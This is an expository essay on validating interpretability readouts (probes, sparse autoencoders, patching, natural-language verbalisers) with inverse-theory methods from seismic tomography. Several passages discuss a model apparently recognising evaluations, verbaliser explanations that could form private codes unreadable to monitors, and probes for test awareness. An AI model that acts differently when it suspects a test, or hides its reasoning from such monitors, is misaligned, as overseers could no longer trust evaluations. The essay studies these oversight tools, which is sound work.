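# Validating interpretability readouts with methods from seismic tomography and inverse theory

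## What seismic tomography and interpretability each try to infer

Seismic tomography, a branch of geophysics, builds images of the Earth's interior from recordings of earthquakes. Nobody can visit the mantle, the roughly 2,900 km of rock between the crust and the core, so seismologists time the waves that cross it and work out where they travel faster or slower than expected. Interpretability research similarly tries to establish what a trained neural network represents and computes as it turns an input into an output. Both fields produce an inferred picture of something nobody has seen directly, and that picture can look more certain than it is.

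*A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography* (Fichtner, Ritsema and Thrastarson, 2025) begins with a quiz that shows the difficulty. It presents twenty unlabelled vertical slices through five recent models of the whole mantle. Each slice is 60 degrees wide, runs from 50 km depth to the core, and shows where shear waves travel faster or slower than in a standard reference Earth. In the first ten, readers have to identify the active subduction zones, where an oceanic plate sinks into the mantle and should appear as a cold slab in which waves travel faster. In the other ten, they look for hotspots, volcanic centres such as Hawaii that geologists commonly attribute to a hot plume, in which waves travel slower, rising from the edge of the core.

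The correct answers are none of the first ten and all of the second ten. None of the slab-like shapes lies within several thousand kilometres of a boundary where plates converge. The hotspot slices are centred on Yellowstone, Easter Island, Iceland, the Galápagos and Hawaii, and none of them contains a slow column. Fichtner and colleagues take this to show that readers tend to see what they expect and to rate a model by how well it matches the textbook. They picked the slices themselves, so a bad score on the quiz gives no error rate for tomography. Still, familiar shapes appear in the wrong places and expected ones are missing, even though all five models are the best explanations of real seismograms that their builders' methods could find. Some of the shapes may not reflect real structure in the Earth. In the Iceland slice, fast and slow patches alternate in a region with poor data coverage,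 probably because the inversion software favours smooth models.

### From travel times to an image

Seismologists measure a wave's arrival time and subtract the time predicted by a reference model of the Earth. The difference is the travel-time anomaly, $\Delta t$. One shear wave from a 1994 earthquake near Fiji grazed the core beneath the Pacific and reached Massachusetts about 9 seconds late. Another, from the Bonin Islands, passed through the same depths beneath Eurasia and reached Germany about 5 seconds early.

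In the simplest treatment the wave follows an infinitely thin path, the ray. Its travel time is then the sum, over all the small pieces of the path, of each piece's length divided by the local velocity. Velocity sits awkwardly in the denominator, so seismologists work with its reciprocal, the slowness $s = 1/v$. If $\Delta s$ is the slowness anomaly, the true slowness minus the slowness in the reference model, then

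$$\Delta t = \int_{\text{ray}} \Delta s(l)\, dl .$$

The travel-time anomaly is the sum of the slowness anomalies along the ray, each weighted by the distance the wave travels through it. A wave that crosses 500 km of rock at 4.9 km/s, where the reference model has 5 km/s, takes 102 seconds instead of 100, so it arrives 2 seconds late if the rest of its path matches the reference.

To put this on a computer, seismologists divide the Earth into $M$ cells and give each cell $j$ a single unknown value $\Delta s_j$. The integral becomes a finite sum. In the nine-cell example that Fichtner and colleagues draw, a ray enters through cell 7, passes through cells 4, 5 and 6, and leaves through cell 3, so

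$$\Delta t = \sum_{j \,\in\, \{7,4,5,6,3\}} \Delta l_j\, \Delta s_j ,$$

where $\Delta l_j$ is the length of the ray inside cell $j$. The other four cells contribute nothing, because the ray never touches them. Every further pair of earthquake and station supplies another equation of this form, and a global study may have millions of them. Stacked together, they read

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{L}\,\mathbf{m} .$$

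The vector $\mathbf{d}$ holds the $N$ measured anomalies and $\mathbf{m}$ the $M$ unknown slowness anomalies. $\mathbf{L}$ is a table with one row per ray and one column per cell, and its entry $L_{ij}$ is the length of ray $i$ inside cell $j$. Computing $\mathbf{d}$ from a given $\mathbf{m}$ is the forward problem, and it takes one multiplication. Tomography has to go the other way and find $\mathbf{m}$ from $\mathbf{d}$, which is the inverse problem. (The system is linear only because the ray paths in $\mathbf{L}$ come from the reference model. Real structure bends the rays, so many studies solve for $\mathbf{m}$, recompute the paths and solve again.)

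The inverse problem is hard because a delay doesn't show where along its path the wave slowed. The Fiji wave could have lost its 9 seconds anywhere along the way. Seismologists place most of the delay near the core because, when they map 35,000 such delays at the points where the waves skirted the core, almost all the waves that passed beneath Africa and the Pacific are late. Those two slow provinces are visible before any inversion. The evidence is far sparser elsewhere, because earthquakes cluster on plate boundaries and most seismometers stand on land. Large parts of the lower mantle therefore go unsampled, yet the finished image assigns them a colour too. In general, infinitely many models fit the data to within their errors, so the software needs an extra criterion to select one.

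### What there is to measure in a network

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$, leaving aside some rescaling steps, as

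$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the token started with. The numbers that the network computes in this way for a particular input are its activations.

A seismologist has no access to the rock, whereas a researcher with a copy of the network can read every activation and weight exactly, and can change them. Interpretability tries to infer a description of these numbers, such as which patterns in $h_\ell$ represent which concepts, which heads perform a given task, or whether the model has classified a prompt as a test. Any such statement that a method produces is a readout. Four kinds of method produce most of the readouts considered here.

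A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher fits to predict a label from activations. The researcher collects activations for sentences already marked as, for example, grammatical or ungrammatical, and fits one weight for each entry of the activation vector. The probe then predicts a label for each sentence in a new test set, and the researcher calculates its accuracy. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) gives results for 25 models on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Probes succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the datasets for the tiny Pythia-14m and on 94.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Where they failed, accuracy was around 50 per cent, the same as guessing. High accuracy alone shows that a linear function can extract the distinction from the activations, whether or not the model uses it,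 but people usually draw the stronger conclusion that the model represents grammaticality. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its mere presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and put a successful probe near the bottom.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a label chosen in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary, so that $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and $z$ is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. In the classic version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, on the total size of the coefficients. The output for each activation is a short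 list of active entries and their strengths. The entries are then labelled, usually by an automated pipeline that looks at the texts where each is most active. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing such entries, lists one labelled "seismic activity and geophysical studies". It is active on 0.005 per cent of tokens, and its direction most raises the scores of "seismic", "Earthquake" and their variants, along with the Chinese and Japanese word for earthquake. People tend to conclude from such evidence that the network has a concept of seismic activity as one of its components. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if it both predicts the concept and has a causal influence on what the model does with it. Good reconstruction and a sensible label do not establish that causal influence.

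Activation patching gets at causes by intervening. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activation of a chosen component with a reference value, often the value it took on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The measurement is how far the output moves:

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $S$ is the component, $\tilde h_S$ the replacement, $f$ the network and $M$ some score of its output, such as the margin by which it prefers "Paris" to "Rome". Doing this for many components gives a table of effects. The claim that follows is about function, and Barez and colleagues give a typical one: "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris." The effect is real evidence of a causal pathway. It does not exclude other pathways that do the same work, and a researcher who stops at the first large number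 may mistake a part of the mechanism for the whole.

Verbalisers are models that describe activations in words. Researchers trained earlier ones, such as "activation oracles", on questions about activations whose answers they already knew from the source text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the language model under study, one to turn an activation into a passage of English and the other to turn the passage back into an activation. The pair is rewarded for reconstructing the original activation closely, and trained pairs capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the difference, an SAE's dictionary entries are labelled after training,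 whereas here an English description replaces the code.

The claims that people draw from verbalisers are the boldest of the four, because they concern what a model thinks but does not say. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these explanations indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations examined. An accurate readout would produce a gap in this direction, but so would text that merely tracked surface differences between benchmark problems and ordinary chat. Some of the text is also wrong. One explanation placed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in the model's input, which did not contain it. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they have nothing to check an invented suspicion against because, as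 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the model's beliefs are unobservable.

### The question, and how much has been published on it

Someone who has to rely on a readout from any of the four methods needs to know which claims about the network's internals the data constrain and which come from the method. Readers of mantle images face the same question in the quiz.

Interpretability results depend partly on the method used. Researchers choose the label for a probe, and the dictionary size and penalty strength for an SAE. In patching, they choose which components to treat as units and what to substitute for them. A verbaliser's training also affects the explanations it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the training with summaries by another Claude model, which tended to use short paragraphs under bold topic headings, and the explanations kept that style to the end. The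 headings clearly aren't a property of the activation, but it is much harder to tell whether a sentence under one of them, such as a claim that the model suspects a test, reflects the activation or the method.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes several failures in interpretability research to the fact that incompatible explanations can fit the same system equally well. The paper distinguishes this from the mistake of measuring one thing and claiming another, as when researchers show that a concept is linearly decodable and conclude that the network computes it. It also acknowledges that identifiability, the statistical term for whether data determine a unique answer, is so far only a "conceptual analogy" in interpretability, because nobody has formulated the field's questions as formal inference tasks.

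Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to borrow explicitly from the theory of inverse problems. They have borrowed little so far, and little of that comes from seismology. Erramilli (2026) comes closest in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writing patching and related measurements as one linear system and using tools from compressed sensing and network tomography, the study of communication networks through indirect measurements. Shi and colleagues also use compressed sensing, to work out when features that share dimensions can be told apart. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) draws on research into aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It presents what it calls the first inverse mapping framework for large language models, which tries to recover the damage done to a model from its errors in naming pictures. Geophysicists have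 also connected neural networks with inverse problems, but for a different purpose. *Neural-networks for geophysicists and their application to seismic data interpretation* (2019) treats the network as the forward problem and its training as the inverse problem, so the unknowns are the weights. It does not discuss what the trained weights mean.

Much of what seismology can offer interpretability therefore still has to be derived, by working out what standard results about inverse problems imply for a probe or an SAE. These results aren't specific to rock, but most assume a linear method. That assumption suits a probe fitted by least squares but not a verbaliser, which has to be checked by experiment instead of algebra. The check follows an order familiar to seismologists. The researcher states the inverse problem, finds what the data leave undetermined, and measures how far the method blurs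 and mixes the true structure. The next steps are to identify what the method's built-in assumptions added, try to recover a known structure planted in the data, and run the method where there is nothing to find. Finally, the researcher tests any remaining claim against interventions that were not used to produce it.

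## Stating the readout as an inverse problem

To check a readout, a researcher first has to write down four things: the unknown that the method tries to find, the data, the forward model and the error. The forward model is the rule that predicts the measurements from an assumed internal structure. In travel-time tomography, the table of ray lengths $\mathbf{L}$ does this job, and the error is whatever part of the measured delays $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{m}$ fails to reproduce. The four interpretability methods have these entries:

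| Method | Unknown | Data | Forward model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Weights $\beta$, one per entry of the activation | Labels $c$ that people gave to the sentences | $c = H\beta$, where each row of $H$ is one sentence's activation | Wrong labels; any part of the label that isn't linear in the activation |
| SAE | The dictionary $D$ and the coefficients $z$ for every activation | Activations $h$ | $h = Dz$, with few nonzero coefficients | The part of $h$ that the reconstruction misses |
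| Activation patching | The effect $x_i$ of each component on the output score | Changes in the score, $\tilde y$ | $\tilde y = Ax$, where each row of $A$ describes one intervention | Nonlinear response, sampling error, badly chosen components |
| Verbaliser | A text that describes the activation | The activation $h$ | A second trained model that turns text into an activation | The distance between the rebuilt activation and $h$ |

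The SAE row is the usual formulation of dictionary learning, and the patching row comes from Erramilli. The probe row is ordinary linear regression, and the verbaliser row restates the training that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use. The comparison of the probe and verbaliser rows with travel-time tomography is derived from standard theory and is not a published result.

The probe's equation has the same form as $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{m}$, with activations in place of tomography's ray lengths. But the probe's data are people's judgements about sentences, so no term in the equation represents what the network does with its activations.

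Training an SAE is a harder inverse problem than seismic tomography, where the ray paths are roughly known. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, compares SAEs with compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than unknowns. Compressed sensing assumes a known dictionary, whereas an SAE has to infer both the dictionary and the coefficients from the activations alone. This is like inferring both the ray paths and the slowness from the same delays. Older dictionary methods search for the best coefficients separately for each activation, which according to Barez and colleagues is too slow for modern language models. An SAE instead uses a trained encoder to predict the coefficients in one step. A missing feature may therefore mean that the dictionary lacks it or that the encoder failed to activate it.

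The weak point of a verbaliser is its forward model, which turns text back into activations. Seismologists take their forward model from the physics of waves, which doesn't depend on the image they hope to find. The verbaliser's forward model learns from the verbaliser's own texts, during the same training. Denamganaï proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that reconstruction scores therefore cannot establish what the words mean. If the verbaliser consistently swapped the meanings of all its words, and the forward model reversed the swap, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person reading the texts would read different claims.

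Starting the training from English summaries discourages such private codes, but training still rewards a text only for making its own activation recoverable, never for ruling out a similar, false account. Denamganaï tested this on verbalisers for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model acting as judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from among rivals that each contained one or two false claims. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when it read the explanations, and 92 to 100 when it read the conversation. Readers could still use the explanations to identify which conversation an activation came from, so the explanations convey the topic far better than the details.

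### Patching as a system of equations

Erramilli's equation, $\tilde y = Ax + w$, has the form of the seismologist's $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{L}\mathbf{m}$ with an error term added. The researcher first chooses components, which may be attention heads, MLP blocks or SAE features, and for each component $i$ a direction $d_i$ in which to push the activation. A mask $a$ then lists how strongly to push each one. The measurement is the resulting change in the output score $f$, averaged over prompts $c$ and divided by the overall size of the push, $\varepsilon$:

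$$\tilde y(a) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[ f_c\!\left(h_c + \varepsilon \sum_i a_i d_i\right) - f_c(h_c) \right].$$

Each mask is one row of $A$. A mask that is nonzero only at heads 2 and 5 measures $a_2 x_2 + a_5 x_5$, which isn't enough to determine either effect separately. Suppose pushing both heads with strength 1 raises the score by 3, while pushing head 2 with strength 1 and head 5 with strength −1 raises it by 1. If the responses are linear, the two equations give $x_2 = 2$ and $x_5 = 1$.

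A transformer isn't linear, so Erramilli has to show when such equations hold. The argument, Lemma 1 of the paper, starts from a Taylor expansion. If $u = \sum_i a_i d_i$ is the combined push, then on any one prompt

$$f(h + \varepsilon u) - f(h) = \varepsilon\, \nabla f(h)^\top u + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, u^\top \nabla^2 f(\xi)\, u ,$$

where $\xi$ is some point between the original activation and the changed one. The first term is a weighted sum over the components. Dividing it by $\varepsilon$ and averaging over prompts gives $\sum_i a_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the average rate at which the score changes as component $i$ begins to move. Everything else goes into the error $w$, and the lemma bounds its size:

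$$|w(a)| \;\le\; \frac{K}{2}\,\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_c \lVert u \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} \;+\; \nu .$$

The first term depends on $K$, the largest curvature of the score along the push, and it grows with the size of the push because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate. The second comes from $\tau$, the inaccuracy in the measured change that remains after subtracting the unmodified run. Dividing by a small $\varepsilon$ magnifies this inaccuracy, so the push has to be small enough to limit the first term but large enough to limit the second. The third term, $\nu$, is the sampling error from averaging over a limited number of prompts.

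The lemma has no term for a badly chosen set of components, although Erramilli lists that among the things $w$ contains. It defines $x$ by whichever directions the researcher picked, so it holds just as well for a poor choice.

Erramilli's mathematics comes from compressed sensing and network tomography rather than seismology. An interpretability researcher can choose every row of $A$, but a seismologist has to use the earthquakes that happen. A mask also changes the network while measuring it, whereas recording a seismic wave doesn't change the mantle. The choice of mask therefore determines both the equation and its error, so $w$ doesn't behave like the independent noise of a textbook inverse problem.

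Some patching studies barely involve an inverse problem. If the researcher changes one component at a time, $A$ is the identity matrix and each measurement is the effect of that change. If gradients are available, a single backward pass gives every $x_i$ for very small changes. The equations become useful when the researcher can only run the network forwards and wants to use fewer runs by changing many components at once.

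Erramilli tried this on a small transformer with 32 components, each a combination of layer and token position. A method that assumes only a few components matter used twelve joint measurements to predict the response to new masks with an $R^2$ of 0.935, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A method without that assumption needed 32 measurements to reach 0.933. Twelve were enough in this network because four components accounted for 98.4 per cent of the sum of the squared effects. They would not have been enough if the effects had been spread evenly over all 32 components.

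### The basis is a hypothesis

A readout's basis is the set of components it uses to describe the network. Erramilli calls the choice of basis an experimental hypothesis and uses Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers, to test what happens when that hypothesis is wrong. Tracr labels the coordinates that hold each variable of the program, so the researcher knows what the network computes and where.

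Two of the compiled programs detect A followed by B in strings of A, B and C. One stores its answer as a number and the other as true or false. Erramilli ran both on all 243 possible inputs and described each program in two bases. The compiler's own basis includes a coordinate for the detector's output. The restricted basis includes only the previous and current symbols, which are available before detection.

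An additive model, which gives each coordinate a separate effect, predicts the detector perfectly in the compiler's basis. In the restricted basis, it explains only about half of the variance. When products of pairs of coordinates are added to the model, $R^2$ returns to 1.0, and the fit selects the right product, "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B".

A short calculation shows where the half comes from. Let $p$ be 1 when the previous symbol is A and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ do the same for a current B. If the symbols are independent and equally likely, each equals 1 a third of the time, and the detector $pq$ can be rewritten as

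$$pq = \left(\tfrac{p}{3} + \tfrac{q}{3} - \tfrac{1}{9}\right) + \left(p - \tfrac13\right)\left(q - \tfrac13\right).$$

The first bracket is the best additive model. It has a variance of 4/81, and so does the remaining product, which no additive model can represent. Even with unlimited data, the best additive model would predict 5/9 when A is followed by B, where the correct answer is 1, and 2/9 when only one of the two conditions holds, where the correct answer is 0.

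Erramilli also checked that the output depends on the detector. Setting the detector's coordinates to zero just before the output destroyed the prediction. Replacing them with an additive model's reconstruction from the inputs restored $R^2$ only to about 0.55, while a reconstruction that included pair terms restored it to 1.00. In the true-or-false program, the additive model had reconstructed the detector's coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but it had learned the common case, in which the pattern is absent, and missed the rare case that matters to the output. SAEs run the same risk because they are also trained on average reconstruction.

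The restricted basis fails because it leaves a coordinate out. This is loosely like a tomographic inversion that omits cells the rays cross, so that the remaining cells have to account for the delay. Rotating the compiler's coordinates instead would have kept the detector additive, but its effect might have spread over many coordinates, and a method that assumes few important components would then have struggled. An ordinary language model has no compiler to identify the missing coordinate. A poor fit gives some warning, but trying every pair of components takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs.

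### Features of the activations or of the model

An SAE learns its basis instead of taking one from the researcher, but this may not avoid the difficulty. Levine asks whether the learned basis captures features that the network uses or is "a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe".

An invented example shows how the dictionary with the fewest active entries can make a simple computation look complicated. Suppose a model represents each of 200 countries as a combination of 20 attributes, such as rainfall and population, and most sentences mention only one country. A dictionary with an entry for every country can rebuild the activation for such a sentence from one active entry, while a dictionary of attributes would need up to 20. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, so the preference for few active entries selects the country dictionary. Now suppose that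 a later layer uses only rainfall to determine whether the model mentions umbrellas. In the country dictionary, this computation appears as up to 200 separate connections. Another part of the model might look up capitals country by country, which the country dictionary would describe well, so no single basis would suit the whole model.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the general objection that activations result from a network's mechanisms, and that decomposing the activations doesn't directly show how to decompose the mechanisms. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) similarly finds that activation methods show what was active on an input and what it did, but don't yet provide a canonical way to divide the model into reusable parts.

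Both papers propose to decompose the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* looks for a set of components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. This takes a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses less memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices.

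In the terms of the table, the weights become the data and the forward model is a sum. This brings the data closer to the mechanism, because the weights determine what the network does on every input, including those the researcher never collected. The answer still isn't unique, because infinitely many sets of components add up to the same weights. The result again depends on an added preference, this time for components that are simple and rarely needed.

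### Naming the quantity

A readout can also go wrong before anyone writes an equation, if its wording claims one quantity and the method measures another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that every interpretability claim should state its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), its intervention class (the set of changes to the network that the claim is about), and its equivalence class (the set of explanations that are equally consistent with the evidence).

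They use the example of refusal, where a model declines to answer. A probe estimates whether the activations $h$ carry information about refusal $y$, meaning that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. Patching sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and estimates the resulting probability of refusal, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$.

The claim quoted earlier, that an MLP "retrieves factual knowledge about Paris", would need rewriting in these terms, which would make it less exciting but allow other researchers to test it. The estimand might be the average fall in the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" when the MLP's activation is replaced. The intervention class would be replacement by values from a stated set of prompts about other cities. The equivalence class would contain every account in which this MLP has that average effect, including those in which it only passes on a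 fact retrieved earlier in the model.

The equivalence class doesn't always have to be small. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier works even if the recovered coordinates are a linear mixture of the true ones. Steering requires recovering the group of directions that belong to a concept, and editing a single fact requires recovering the individual coordinate.

It is less certain how often researchers overstate the quantity. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged strength largely by verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure partly reflects the field's vocabulary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating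 the assumptions under which the data support the causal claim. They report the same for another 30, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't check whether the full texts had such a section.

Unstated assumptions can lead to a wrong conclusion even when an experiment gives the expected result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching along a chosen set of directions can change a model's behaviour as intended and still give a false impression of how the model works. In one case, as Lin and Liu recount it, a direction at right angles to the supposed feature produced the same change, so it was wrong to conclude that the feature had caused the effect, even though the effect itself was estimated correctly.

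### How far the comparison with the Earth goes

Interpretability resembles tomography in its logic of inference, since in both fields several answers fit the data and researchers add a preference to pick one. Interpretability has better data, however, because researchers can read activations without measurement noise. When an SAE fails to reconstruct part of an activation, the error therefore doesn't come from the measurement.

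A researcher can also run new experiments when two explanations fit equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Seismologists can add stations and wait for more earthquakes, but they can't heat one part of the mantle to see which arrival times change. However, some interventions put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. When Erramilli zeroed the detector in the true-or-false program, both its "true" and its "false" coordinate became zero, and the output was worse than a constant guess at the average. The poor output came from the impossible input, so it isn't evidence of how the detector normally works.

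The unknown in seismic tomography is the slowness of the rock, which doesn't depend on how the model divides the Earth into cells. Two groups with different grids can therefore compare their values at the same point. A network may have no quantity that is independent of the analyst's choices in this way. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has to assume that activations are linear combinations of "ground-truth features" before it can examine whether an SAE finds them.

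Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025) that cast doubt on such a unique set. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. This alone could be harmless, since a fine grid also shows details that a coarse grid leaves out. But Leask and colleagues also found that features of the larger SAE split into combinations of features from the smaller one, so features that had looked like basic units were composites.

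The two problems also differ in their forward models. In seismology, physics predicts how long a wave takes to cross rock of a given slowness, and laboratory measurements can check the prediction without any image of the mantle. No comparable law predicts the activation that a concept such as "suspects a test" should produce. An SAE is built on the assumption that the concept adds a fixed direction to the activation, and a verbaliser's reconstructor learns a rule from examples.

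The difficulty disappears if the unknown is an input instead of a concept. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) generates texts that produce activations close to a given one. The network is then an exact forward model, because running it on a candidate text gives the activation to compare with the given one. Somebody still has to decide what the generated texts have in common, and there is no forward model for that concept.

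A network's output after a specified change is a fact as definite as slowness. A readout that predicts this output can be right or wrong whether or not the model has a single true set of features, and researchers can check the prediction by running the model.

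## Finding what the data leave undetermined

A measurement can depend on a quantity without being enough to determine it. Fichtner and colleagues illustrate this with an Earth of only two cells. If no ray crosses cell 1, the travel times carry no information about its slowness, and more rays through cell 2 don't help. Now suppose that a single ray crosses both cells, travels a distance of 1 in each, and has a travel-time anomaly of 2. Then

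$$2 = \Delta s_1 + \Delta s_2 .$$

The delay is sensitive to both cells, because a change in either one alters it, but it does not resolve their separate values, since (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−5, 7) all fit. Timing the same path again would measure the delay more precisely but would not narrow the choice between these pairs. To find both values, seismologists need a second ray that crosses the cells in a different proportion.

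### The null space

A patching experiment can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose a researcher wants to know the effects $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ of three attention heads on an output score, and that the responses are linear. Pushing heads 1 and 2 together raises the score by 3, and pushing heads 2 and 3 together doesn't change it:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 0 .$$

The effects (3, 0, 0) fit both measurements, but so does every other answer of the form

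$$(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (3, 0, 0) + t\,(1, -1, 1),$$

whatever the value of $t$. The multiples of (1, −1, 1) make up the null space, the set of changes to the answer that leave every predicted measurement the same. With $t = 0$, head 1 does all the work. With $t = -3$ the effects are (0, 3, −3), so head 1 does nothing, while head 2 raises the score and head 3 lowers it by the same amount. These are very different accounts of the network, and both fit perfectly.

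The two measurements still determine the difference between head 1's effect and head 3's, because $x_1 - x_3 = (3 + t) - t = 3$ in every solution. In general, the data determine a weighted sum $w^\top x$ if and only if $w^\top n = 0$ for every $n$ in the null space. For $x_1 - x_3$, the weights are (1, 0, −1), and their dot product with the null vector (1, −1, 1) is 0. For $x_1$ alone, the weights are (1, 0, 0) and the dot product is 1, so the data do not determine $x_1$.

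The researcher can use this rule to judge a new experiment before running it. Pushing head 1 up and head 3 down measures $x_1 - x_3$, which must equal 3 if the linear model holds. This experiment could show that the model is wrong, but it can't narrow down the three effects. Pushing heads 1 and 3 up together measures $x_1 + x_3 = 3 + 2t$, which determines $t$ and therefore all three effects. For example, a result of 5 gives $t = 1$ and the effects (4, −1, 1).

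Any answer is the sum of a part that produces the data and a part in the null space, which *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* describes as "invisible" to the imaging system. Here (3, 0, 0) is the sum of (2, 1, −1), which accounts for both measurements, and (1, −1, 1), which contributes nothing to either, so if a method returns (3, 0, 0), the (1, −1, 1) part came from the method.

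Real measurements contain errors, so directions that change the predictions only slightly are also undetermined in practice. *Nullspace shuttles* (Deal and Nolet, 1996) therefore defines a generalised null space, which includes every direction whose effect on the data falls below a chosen tolerance. In one synthetic experiment, 785 of the 900 directions were enough to account for 99.0 per cent of the variance in the data, so the model could change a great deal along the other 115 without noticeably worsening the fit.

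### What a probe's training set leaves open

For a linear probe, the minimum size of the null space can be found by counting equations and unknowns. Suppose that each activation has 4,096 entries and the researcher has labelled 500 sentences. The probe's equation, $c = H\beta$, then has 500 rows and 4,096 unknown weights. The rows can constrain at most 500 independent directions, which leaves at least 4,096 − 500 = 3,596 directions of the probe vector unconstrained. This minimum is the same for any network and any set of labels with these dimensions.

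If $v$ is one of those directions, then $Hv = 0$, and the probes $\beta$ and $\beta + v$ give identical outputs on all 500 sentences. On a new activation $h$, their outputs differ by $h^\top v$. The training data therefore determine the probe's output on the training activations and on weighted sums of them. In general, they don't determine the probe's weight on a particular neuron, or the angle between the probe vector and another direction, such as one a researcher uses to steer the model.

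Software usually doesn't show this freedom. Least-squares routines often return the shortest vector that fits, and gradient descent started from zero reaches the same one. That vector has no component in the null space, but the sentences provide no more evidence for zero there than for any other value.

Extra sentences help only if their activations vary in new directions. Ten thousand sentences built from one template could still leave thousands of directions almost unconstrained. Accuracy on held-out sentences is a useful check because it depends on $h^\top v$ for activations outside the training set, but this check fails when the held-out sentences share a flaw with the training sentences.

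For example, suppose one entry of the activation, $a$, is 1 when the model represents the prompt as a likely test, and another, $b$, is 1 when the prompt is formatted like a benchmark. In every prompt the researcher collected, $a = b$. A probe that reads only $a$ and a probe that reads only $b$ then both score perfectly on the training and test sets. The null space contains (1, −1), so weight can move from $b$ to $a$ without changing the probe's output on any of these prompts. But if the model represents a benchmark-style prompt as a real request, the probe that reads $a$ returns 0 and the probe that reads $b$ returns 1. This is the two-cell problem again, with every ray travelling equally far through both cells. To distinguish the probes, the researcher needs prompts in which $a$ and $b$ differ.

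### Moving along the null space

Seismologists can use Deal and Nolet's null-space shuttle to find out how different an acceptable answer can be. Deal and Nolet developed it to clean up images after an inversion without spoiling the fit to the data, as filters that smooth an image or sharpen its edges usually do. The shuttle takes the difference between the original image and the filtered one, keeps only the part that lies in the null space, and adds that part to the original. This moves the image as far towards the filtered version as possible without contradicting the data.

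The same operation can test a claim. Suppose the researcher studying three heads has the estimate (3, 0, 0) and wonders whether head 1 might have no effect. The proposed change is (−3, 0, 0), which would set head 1's effect to zero. The null-space part of this change is (−1, 1, −1). Adding it to the estimate gives (2, 1, −1), which fits both measurements with a smaller effect for head 1. Adding it to the original estimate three times gives (0, 3, −3), which also fits both measurements, so the data are consistent with head 1 having no effect.

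A global model has far too many cells for anyone to calculate its null space directly. De Wit, Trampert and van der Hilst (2012), in *Toward quantifying uncertainty in travel time tomography using the null-space shuttle*, get round this by using the inversion software itself. They take a test structure $m_t$, calculate the travel times it would produce, and invert these as if they were real data. The software returns $R m_t$, where $R$ is the resolution matrix, which maps a true structure to its estimate. Whatever the software failed to return lies approximately in the null space:

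$$m_{\text{null}} \approx m_t - R m_t = (I - R)\, m_t .$$

They then add a multiple $\alpha$ of this to the original image and check that the misfit stays within tolerance. No such check can cover every acceptable model, but *Null-space shuttles for uncertainty analysis* (2019) points out that calculating individual acceptable models is feasible even when describing the whole set isn't.

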